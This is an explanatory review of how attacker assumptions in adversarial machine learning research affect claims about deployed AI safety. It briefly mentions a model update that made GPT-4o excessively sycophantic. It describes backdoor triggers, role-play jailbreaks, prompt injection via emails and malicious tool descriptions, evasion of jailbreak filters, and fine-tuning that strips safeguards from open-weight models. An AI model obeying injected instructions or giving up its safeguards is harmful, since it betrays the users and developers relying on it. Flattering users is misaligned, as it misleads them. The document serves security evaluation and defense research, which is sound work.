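# How threat-model choices in adversarial machine learning papers shape conclusions about the safety of deployed AI

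## What a threat model is, and how a paper's result becomes a claim about a deployed system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems; breaking into the server that runs a model falls under ordinary cybersecurity. The field's two main kinds of paper are attack papers, which present a way to make a model misbehave, and defense papers, which present a way to prevent this and report how well it worked in tests. Every such paper makes assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. These assumptions, together with what the defender can do, form the paper's threat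 model. Anyone using a paper to judge whether a deployed AI system is safe has to ask how well its threat model matches the people who will actually attack that system.

### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard example, small changes to a stop sign cause a vision system to label it a speed limit sign.

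Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker alters the training data or the model itself to change how the model behaves. Developers of large models collect much of their data from the web, sometimes using published lists of addresses. An attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A backdoor is a change that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. For example, an image classifier might label every picture correctly unless it contains a square of white pixels, in which case the classifier gives whatever label the attacker chose.

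A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might, for example, present a request for bomb-making instructions as role-play. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker diverts the model from the user's task by placing instructions in content the model reads. For example, text in an email might make an AI assistant forward the recipient's private messages to a stranger.

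### The parts of a threat model

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), a paper on program security, notes that any system can withstand an adversary who observes and corrupts nothing, while no system can withstand an omnipotent one. The threat models of interest lie between these extremes, and five things determine where.

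The first part of a threat model is the attacker's goal. Some attackers succeed by causing any error, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless program is flagged as malicious. Attackers also need a motive. Carlini and colleagues remark that the often-cited threat to self-driving cars may matter little in practice, because attackers may have little financial reason to make cars misread signs.

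A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, with or without confidence scores. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, a convention from cryptography, researchers usually assume the attacker knows how the defense works.

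Permitted actions are what the attacker may do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort them by how much freedom the attacker has over the input. In the strictest case, the attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. Looser cases let the attacker change the input visibly as long as its content survives, submit anything that would not arouse suspicion, or submit anything that carries a required payload, such as a program that still works as malware. In the loosest case, the attacker may submit any input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that language model researchers almost always leave the input unrestricted, and that some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model.

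The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change or spend: the size of an input change, the number of queries, computing, money, or the amount of poisoned data. In image research it has an exact form. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and D for a measure of the distance between them. The attacker may use any x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the budget; a common choice lets each pixel move by at most 8/255 of its range. One standard measure of a model f's robustness is then the average, over inputs x with correct labels y, of

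max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input one takes the worst alteration that the budget permits. The threat model is thus inside the formula, and two papers with different values of ε, or different choices of D, have measured different quantities.

Finally, a threat model covers what the defender can do and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The operator of a real service can monitor its users, ban accounts, cap the number of queries or repair a weakness after an attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second has a large advantage, because an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them.

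An attacker fixes a static attack in advance, without regard to the defense being tested, but designs or optimizes an adaptive attack against that particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider testing with static attacks alone to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier defenses and have no reason to expect them to work well on a new one.

### Stronger and weaker attackers

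Suppose attackers A and B want the same thing from the same system, and B can do everything A can and perhaps more. Any attack that works for A also works for B, so a defense that withstands everything B can do also withstands everything A can do. The same reasoning applies to the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of attack goals, that a scoring rule counts as successful. If s(A) and s(B) are the highest rates A and B can achieve, then s(A) ≤ s(B). Carlini and colleagues use a case of this rule when they recommend white-box tests, since robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the other way around.

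An attack paper overstates the danger when its attacker is stronger than the attackers a deployed system actually faces, and a defense paper overstates safety when its attacker is weaker than they are.

Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally, past an automated filter that compares streams with the original broadcast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these pirates cannot see the filter's weights, can crop or re-film the picture as they like, and can try from twenty accounts. At best they get 40 streams in 100 past the filter. A defense paper tests the filter against an attacker who may make only invisible changes and has one try, and 2 streams in 100 pass. An attack paper tests it against an attacker who has the weights, can alter the stream in any way and has unlimited tries, and 95 in 100 pass. A broadcaster that reads the defense paper's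 result as "the filter stops 98%" will underestimate how many pirated streams get through, and one that budgets for the attack paper's 95 will overestimate it.

The broadcaster does not know that the pirates' true success rate is 40 in 100. From the two papers, it can conclude only that the rate is between 2 and 95, a range too wide to be of much use. It would have learned far more if the strong attacker had succeeded only 3 times in 100, because the pirates could then do no better, or if the weak attacker had succeeded 60 times, because the pirates would then do at least as well.

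All of this assumes that each team found the best attack available to its attacker, and researchers can seldom be sure of that. They measure only the attacks they run, so their results give a lower bound on s, not an upper bound. A defense paper may grant its attacker the weights and then run an attack that uses them poorly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, check for this using the rule that a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. If a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is probably faulty, and its low success rate is not evidence that the model is safe. A success rate that stays flat as the permitted change grows also suggests a faulty attack.

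Many pairs of attackers also can't be ranked by strength. An attacker who has the model's weights but can only change pixels slightly is neither stronger nor weaker than one who lacks the weights but can crop the image. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, therefore warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models. Researchers on security protocols compare attackers more systematically. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes work that arranges attackers in a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs are comparable and others are not, and computes the strongest threat models under which a security property holds and the weakest under which it fails. This method requires proofs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on.

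A small change in the assumed attacker can overturn a paper's conclusion. In distillation, someone trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher", and developers would like to stop competitors from doing this through their public interfaces. One defense, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's outputs so that a student learns badly from them but ordinary customers still find them useful. In the original test, the attacker sent each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trained on the responses as received. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) kept the same models, questions and training set-up but let the attacker clean up the collected text before training. The cleanup needed no extra queries or knowledge of the defense, yet it raised the student's accuracy significantly above the original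 figure.

Libon and colleagues propose that every threat model in this area state the total number of queries, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has, and an interface profile, meaning everything the provider lets a customer send and see. They are also concerned that lawyers and policymakers may come to rely on a defense because it passed a test against an unspecified attacker.

### One success against every attempt

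An attack paper needs only one example to prove its claim that some attack within the threat model succeeds. A defense paper claims that every attack within the threat model fails, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure.

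More random testing may not reveal the failures an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker may search directly for an input that causes one. They therefore advise people who propose a defense to try as hard as they can to break it. How strongly failed attacks support a defense depends on how serious those attacks were.

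A defense paper's claim to withstand every attack covers only the attacks its threat model allows, and Carlini and colleagues hold attack papers to the same limits. If a paper claims that its defense withstands changes whose overall size, by one measure of distance, is at most 1.5, an attack that keeps to some other limit, such as 0.1 on any single pixel, does not refute the claim. The attack may still show that the defense is of little practical use. A defense paper can therefore be correct about its own claim while a system that relies on the defense is easy to attack.

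Zhang (2026) writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". Zhang thinks this helps to explain why attack papers outnumber defense papers. Among the papers cited in 16 review articles, 644 presented attacks and 518 presented defenses. One success under favorable conditions shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work under other conditions. Zhang's example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the updates produced during a model's training. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, which is not the case in many real training runs.

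### Six premises between a paper and a deployed system

A deployed system is the model in use together with its filters, monitoring, account rules, other software and human review. To carry a paper's result over to such a system, a reader needs six premises:

1. Real attackers have the access that the paper assumes.
2. They can make the input changes that the paper assumes.
3. They can spend the effort that the paper assumes.
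4. They respond to the defense as the paper assumes.
5. The deployed system behaves like the model that the researchers tested.
6. What the researchers scored as a success is a real harm.

A well-written threat model does not make any of these true. It defines a hypothetical attacker, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that this attacker may have nothing to do with real attackers.

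Papers tend to assume that attackers have more access than they do in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often gives the attacker information that is seldom available in practice. Papers can also make the opposite error by assuming that attackers are more limited in how they can change inputs than they really are. People who pirate boxing broadcasts, for example, don't need invisible alterations, because their viewers will tolerate a badly cropped picture. A defense that stops only invisible alterations will therefore seem more effective in a paper than it is against these pirates.

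Some researchers deliberately make extreme assumptions about an attacker's effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of language-model defenses, gives its attackers a large amount of computation because it tests whether a defense works at all, and explicitly not how hard it is to break. That is a reasonable question, but a company that wants to know whether fraudsters will find an attack worthwhile also needs to know how much the attack costs, which this kind of result does not show.

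A threat model can include an attacker who knows the defense but does not adapt to it. *Omni* (2020), a defense against adversarial examples, assumes the attacker knows the defense but expressly excludes attacks designed against it. Results obtained under those assumptions provide little evidence about an attacker who uses that knowledge. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, likewise holds that a test of one fixed attack on one fixed defense cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defense or can keep trying.

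The stronger-and-weaker rule gives the direction of the error for the first four premises, which all concern what the attacker can do, but not for the fifth. Grosse and colleagues note that most academic papers study a model on its own, while companies generally build models into larger systems. A filter or an account ban may stop an attack that works on the bare model, but software that lets a model read email or run code gives attackers routes that a test of the bare model did not cover.

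The sixth premise depends on the scoring rule. According to Rando and colleagues, many automated jailbreak graders count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, which inflates the apparent danger. *Towards Safe World Models* asks researchers to report success only at the deepest level they have demonstrated. For example, changing the pixels that a robot's model predicts does not by itself demonstrate a successful attack on the robot's control. A score based on visibility alone can also miss harm, because a barely visible change to an input may reliably reverse the robot's choice of plan and make it break a safety constraint.

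A paper's threat model can make the attacker stronger than real attackers in one way and weaker in another. For example, the attacker may have the model's full weights, which few real attackers have, but never adapt to the defense, which real attackers may well do. The paper's result could then overstate or understate the risk to a deployed system, and readers can't tell which until someone repeats the test with a more realistic attacker.

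## What papers assume about attackers, compared with what practitioners report

Researchers have compared the attackers in papers with real ones by counting what papers assume and by asking companies what outsiders can do with their systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defenses against such attacks. The title comes from a common complaint in industry. Many academic attacks compute gradients, which usually requires access to the model's weights, but practitioners at a 2022 research seminar repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

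### The 88 conference papers

Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning. Images were the test data in 63%, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious motive. About 20% ran experiments on a system in real use, though Apruzzese and colleagues counted leniently, including popular ready-made models such as the object detector YOLO. None of the papers tested what they call an invisible system, one whose ordinary users may not learn whether, when or why it reacted to them.

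Of the 88 papers, 57% tried to measure the cost of an attack or defense, usually as a number of queries or a loss of accuracy. Only three gave a cost in money. Two priced the necessary queries at a few dollars, and the third used projectors that started at a few hundred dollars. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, none of the papers measured human effort.

For access, they recorded whether the weakest attacker in each paper knows the model's parameters, knows what kind of data the model takes, can see its output, or has any power over its training data. They chose not to total the answers because every paper described a different scenario, so their review gives no percentage for white-box access. They do report that attack papers commonly limit their attackers in some way, while most defense papers cautiously assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge.

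The papers' own labels would not have made the counting easier, because they are used inconsistently. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper describes almost the same attacker as the second but calls it "gray-box". One black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data, while another has ready-made models for the same task to practice on. The labels also usually cover only what the attacker knows about the model, so papers still call an attacker white-box if it knows every weight but not how the system prepares its inputs.

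The review covers only four conferences, all on security, so it leaves out work published at machine learning conferences. Its latest papers date from 2021, before the current generation of chatbots.

### How people attack working detectors

Alongside the review, Apruzzese and colleagues present case studies from industry. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which judges web pages by their appearance.

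In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest differed from anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The attackers behind the 100 pages used simple tricks, some of which phishers have used for decades. They had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20, and some pages combined several methods.

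This is decent evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that it is seldom possible to tell from a finished page how the attacker made it. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a more sophisticated attack had caused the detector to classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, analysts would not have received that page.

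Spammers on Facebook face a series of checks. The company first looks for signs of automation, and this check alone stops attacks that send many queries quickly. It then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its activity, such as posting speed, differs from that of ordinary users. Classifiers examine the content of a post only after these checks, and the attacks in papers usually target these classifiers. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which check was responsible, and identical posts may get different responses.

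These checks work well against spammers, who have to post in bulk because a single spam post earns very little. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the activity check will miss someone who posts rarely and carefully imitates a normal user. Such an attack makes little sense for selling counterfeit sunglasses, but it could suit an attacker who needs only one post to get through. The case study gives no figures for how much spam each check stops.

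Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet in an online exchange with researchers that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking past each other. Companies prioritize attacks at scale, while many papers study subtle ones, so an attack may expose a real weakness and still be a low priority for a company.

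A 2021 contest gave rare evidence of how long attacks take. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They could see each detector's score but not its workings. Four teams got every page past every detector, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, the usual measure of an attacker's effort in papers, but its two members finished on day 42, the last day, while one person had completed the 608-query attack by day 12. These dates don't show how many hours anyone worked, and the winners had a reason to wait, because a public leaderboard showed them what they had to beat. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right that the largely automated attack with nearly 10,000 queries took less human effort than the one with 320.

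A 2020 malware contest had a round for defenders and a round for attackers. The winning defense stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted, but the winning attackers used a simple, well-known technique to get all 50 of their samples past every detector, including that one.

The case studies support only part of the industry complaint. The contestants had no access to model weights, and the phishers almost certainly had none either, so neither group could carry out the attacks described in papers that assume white-box access. But they often succeeded anyway, so a company can't conclude that its detector is safe just because attackers lack the access that papers assume.

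Researchers in some fields still make this complaint. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, argues that real attackers cannot compute gradients through a deployed detector and that these detectors are not designed for outsiders to query. It concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field. That may be right about those defenses, but attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker still needs feedback from the detector, or a similar model to practice on, so how much access companies allow matters even without gradients.

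### What 271 practitioners reported

From April to July 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran an anonymous 43-question survey of people who build AI systems, in which each respondent described one project. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question. The percentages are generally out of all 271, so missing answers make them lower than the shares among people who answered each question.

Four of the questions covered third-party access to the training data, the model's inputs, its outputs and its weights. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, let third parties send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% allowed no access, 7.4% allowed inputs only, and 1.8% allowed access to all four. A quarter of respondents left at least one of the four questions blank. Excluding those respondents, the share allowing only inputs and outputs rises to about 44% and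 the share allowing no access to about 34%.

Attackers would have had enough access for white-box evasion (an attack with adversarial examples) on 4.1% of the reported models, and for black-box evasion on 34.6%. Assuming white-box access therefore gives attackers far more access than they would have to most of these systems, while assuming black-box access is realistic for a large minority. Grosse and colleagues did not attack any of the systems, so the percentages show only where attackers could have attempted evasion, and some of the 34.6% might have withstood it.

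Other features of the survey also lower these figures. Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees and counted only outsiders as third parties, so neither figure includes hostile customers. Only 51.7% of respondents had models in production, and a model still in development may be closed to outsiders just because the company hasn't released it yet. Limited access also does not show that a company has thought about attackers, since respondents who knew more about AI security did not report significantly tighter access.

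Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that attacks need. They took the numbers for attacks from existing reviews of black-box evasion and of model stealing, in which an attacker builds a copy of a model from its outputs.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need this many (of 11) | Model-stealing papers that need this many (of 40) | Practitioners who allow this many |
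|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most evasion papers study attacks that need 100 to 1,000 queries, and hardly any practitioners set their limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues list this among the ways in which research is too generous to the attacker, but an attack that needs 500 queries is also possible where the limit is 50,000 or where there is none, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Adding up the rows from 100 queries upward gives about 29% of practitioners; Grosse and colleagues do the same calculation for model stealing. An attack that needed only a few queries would be possible for about 44%. Papers whose attacks need several hundred queries therefore miss a sizable group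 of systems that could be attacked with fewer. The group without limits could also shrink quickly, since a company can add a limit at any time.

The comparison is rougher for poisoned training data. In an earlier review that Grosse and colleagues used, the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered 10 to 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could reach their training data. Most backdoor attacks also require the attacker to send the model an input containing the trigger, and only 4.7% of practitioners said that outsiders could both reach the training data and send inputs to the model.

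An attacker might instead tamper with public data before a company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the share of training data from public sources as a stand-in for the share an attacker could alter. By that measure, 30.3% of practitioners had no alterable data and 20.4% had less than 10%. At most 10.7% fell in the 10 to 30% range common in the papers, and at most 30.3% had more. The last two figures are estimates, because the questionnaire's ranges did not match those in the papers, and 20.7% of respondents gave no answer.

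As with queries, a company above the range is open to any attack within it. If half of a company's data is public, an attacker could in principle alter 20% of the total. But few attackers could control that much of what a company gathers from many websites, so using the public share as a stand-in probably exaggerates the danger, as do papers that assume 10 to 30%. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model that a company later trains further, which requires no access to the company's data. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) had trained someone else's model further on their own data, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this case.

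Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about 6%, but that covers only chance, not bias from how they recruited. They used social media, personal contacts and online groups, which reached mainly English speakers in Europe and North America. The answers also depend on what respondents knew about their own systems. Attackers may find a way in that the developers overlooked, which would make the real exposure higher.

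### Chatbots and agents

The 2023 survey is a poor guide to today's language-model products. It was conducted early in their spread, and Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. About 53% of respondents described models that take between 10 and 1,000 input features, far fewer than a system that reads long documents and browses the web. Only a third of the surveyed projects let outsiders query their models, while a public chatbot allows this for anyone with an account. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have white-box access to it.

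*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest count of assumptions about attackers. It covers agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and act on a user's behalf. Of the 274 papers it reviews, 77 are about threats and state what access the attacker has. Among those 77, 51.9% assume the attacker can only send queries, and 27.3% assume no access to the model at all. The remaining papers, about a fifth, assume more access, such as to the agent's hidden instructions or its weights.

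An attacker with no access to the model can still manipulate an agent through the text it reads. Shahriar and colleagues describe ToolHijacker, an attack in which the attacker publishes a description of a malicious tool and waits for agents to find and select it. It succeeded in up to 96.7% of attempts against GPT-4o on one benchmark, without the attacker sending the agent any queries.

The complaint that papers assume attackers have too much access to models does not fit most of these papers. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls query access the most realistic assumption for commercial applications and notes that prompt injection can succeed with that access alone. Persistent backdoors often require deeper access, so the complaint may still apply to papers about them. The 51.9% does not prove that researchers have become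 more realistic over time, because Apruzzese and colleagues produced no earlier percentage to compare it with, and the 77 papers exclude any that never state the attacker's access.

A paper can limit the attacker to querying the model and still make generous assumptions about access to the rest of the agent. Shahriar and colleagues list powers that matter for agents but that the older scheme has no category for: writing to an agent's memory, publishing content that it will retrieve, controlling a tool that it uses, or sending messages between cooperating agents. Someone who controls a tool that a company's agent uses every day may know nothing about the model and still be more powerful than nearly all of the company's real attackers.

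*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker's position and persistence as well as knowledge and goal. The attacker may be an outsider who can plant content, a user with limited rights, or someone who can compromise a supplier of models or tools. The attacker may interact with the agent once or attack it over many sessions. Companies would have to report who holds these positions around their agents before anyone could judge whether papers assume them too readily. The access questions that Grosse and colleagues asked in 2023 covered only training data, inputs, outputs and weights.

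## Attacker knowledge: full access, query access and secrecy

Papers can use "black-box" for attackers who see different things, so comparing them requires a finer scale. An attacker with white-box access has the most knowledge. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs but gets scores back: a probability for every label or, from a language model, for every possible next word fragment. Below that, the attacker sees only the final output, such as a label or a passage of text. At the lowest level, the attacker cannot send any queries before the real attack. For example, someone who writes malware for one victim's computer may have no way to test it on the victim's scanner.

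An attacker who cannot query the target can still try a transfer attack, which means building an adversarial example on a substitute model, to which they have full access, and hoping that the target makes the same mistake. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, that success depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that jailbreaks can also transfer, so attackers can craft them on open models and then use them on hosted ones such as ChatGPT.

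Seeing a model's scores can help an attacker a great deal. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score nearly always succeeded.

An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from its knowledge of the model. An attacker may have a model's weights without knowing that a filter screens its inputs, or may have read a paper about the filter without having any weights. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense except the random numbers that a randomized defense draws while it runs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack on MELON, a prompt-injection detector, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it.

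### Comparisons between unequal attackers

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks by whether the attacker can send queries, what those queries return, and how much data the attacker has that resembles the target's training data. Some of the most realistic combinations had few attacks or none. Commercial image services often return scores for only the few most likely labels, but only one attack was explicitly designed for this case. No attack assumed an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although anyone can download such data.

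These gaps make published success rates a poor guide to what such attackers could do. Suya and colleagues built a new attack for a service that returns only the top score. It clearly beat the existing attack for that setting, but an older attack that ignored the score mostly beat both. Researchers had evidently not found the best attack for this level of access.

Papers also compare attacks whose attackers have different resources. One paper compared its new method, ODS-RGF, which used four ready-made substitute models, with the Square Attack, which used none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four models. They first tried examples built on the substitutes, and ran the Square Attack only where those examples failed to transfer. The average fell to 117 queries, and every attack succeeded, compared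 with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. Most of the new method's apparent advantage came from the substitute models.

A company relying on the original numbers might cap each account at 500 queries because the better attack needed 1,242 on average. It would still be exposed to an attack that needed 117. These experiments all used image classifiers, and Suya and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how well such comparisons apply to areas like malware detection.

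### Why assume a fully informed attacker?

Kerckhoffs's principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Applied to machine learning, and extended to the weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. Designs leak.
2. Secrets are hard to replace once they have leaked.
3. Attackers can learn what they need by sending queries, even if nothing leaks.
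4. A defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands everyone who knows less.

Researchers should therefore test defenses against an attacker who knows everything.

Designs leak more easily than weights. An employee can describe the idea behind a filter in a sentence, and an academic defense is public from the day its paper appears. A large model's weights are an enormous file that its owner can guard. Jain and colleagues cite the secrecy of ChatGPT's weights as a reason to test against attackers who lack them. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy could have the machine but not the key, so how his principle applies here depends on whether the weights are more like the machine or the key.

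Weights make a poor secret key because a key should be quick to change if it leaks. A company can quickly rewrite a hidden instruction and can retrain a small filter fairly cheaply, but replacing a large model's weights requires another expensive training run. The company also has to notice the leak before it can replace anything, and a replacement may not help much. Attacks on an old filter may transfer to a new one trained on nearly the same data.

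Attackers can learn a lot from queries, though seldom everything. Copying a model through its outputs takes many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least 4 million to copy classifiers of very small images. But an attacker needs only a substitute with the same weak points, which Suya and colleagues consider an easier goal. An attacker who searches directly for a working input may need only hundreds or thousands of queries. The premise is therefore sound for services that allow many queries and doubtful for those that allow few.

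The fourth premise follows from the rule about stronger and weaker attackers, but it seldom applies. Jain and colleagues observe that defenses have yet to achieve perfect white-box robustness, even when attackers may make only small changes. A defense's failure against an informed attacker doesn't show how well it would do against less informed ones. White-box tests of language models may also be weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient attacks on these models unreliable, while its human testers, who had only limited information, broke every defense it studied.

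The argument gives good reason to assume that attackers know how a defense works, but much weaker reason to assume that they have a hosted model's weights.

### Two objections

Jain and colleagues object that white-box jailbreak tests give the attacker enough access to make a jailbreak unnecessary. Anyone who holds a language model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The objection is a good one when the attacker wants harmful answers from a model they run themselves, but it does not cover every attacker who knows the weights. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on an open model. An outsider who plants instructions in an email can study the same weights but cannot change the copy on the company's servers. For prompt injection, it is therefore realistic to assume an attacker who has white-box knowledge but cannot retrain the model. Attacks built on open models also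 matter because they may transfer to hosted ones.

The other objection is that defenses against poorly informed attackers still have value. Jain and colleagues say that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters. They offer no measurements for either system, but they did test language-model defenses against both attackers who knew about the defense and attackers who didn't.

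One defense was a filter that blocks improbable text, since the automated jailbreaks of the time contained gibberish. It caught virtually all of them. When attackers also tried to produce more ordinary text, their attempts almost always passed the simple filter, but only 17 to 32% of them, depending on their length, passed a stricter version that checked short stretches of text. The stricter filter also flagged about 9% of harmless requests.

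Another defense used a second model to reword each request before it reached the main model. This cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna, a small open model, from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack. That attacker had not adapted the attack to the rewording. When Jain and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of a rewording model, they found an input whose adversarial text survived the rewording unchanged, though they showed only one example. They left open whether an attacker could succeed knowing that a company rewords requests but without having the rewording model, which is the case most relevant to a real service.

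A defense like this can be worth having if its maker states what it is for. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impregnable. The comparison is less reassuring for defenses that depend on secrecy because, unlike a safe's rating, their protection may not last once attackers read about them.

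### A model with published weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that users can trivially disable any filter supplied with the model, and that developers cannot recall a model once they release it. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this for users' copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

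Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user chooses. Qi and colleagues re-tested two of them. One, RepNoise, had reportedly refused more than 90% of harmful requests even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original test always presented the examples in the same order, but Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (settings for how far each training step moves the weights), the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

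The other safeguard, TAR, is meant to keep a model from using knowledge about weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to prove robust in the paper's own tests. The tests used a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. Qi and colleagues repeated three fine-tuning attacks, two of which the original paper had reported as complete failures and one as reaching about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model. Further training on biology text that TAR was not meant to suppress also restored much of the score, so the knowledge had probably remained in the model.

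Qi and colleagues kept the attackers' access the same in these re-runs. Repeating the attack was enough to make it succeed, and someone who has the weights can repeat an attack in private until it works.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested a larger set of 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses. It used nine kinds of tampering and searched over 40 settings for each attack. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74.

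Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Papers that propose safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams attack them, the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps. The two figures are hard to compare because one step can process many examples (32 or 64 in the TAR attacks). They estimate that even a safeguard that resists thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome. Removing whole scientific fields from the training data appears to protect models more durably, but such a model may still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook.

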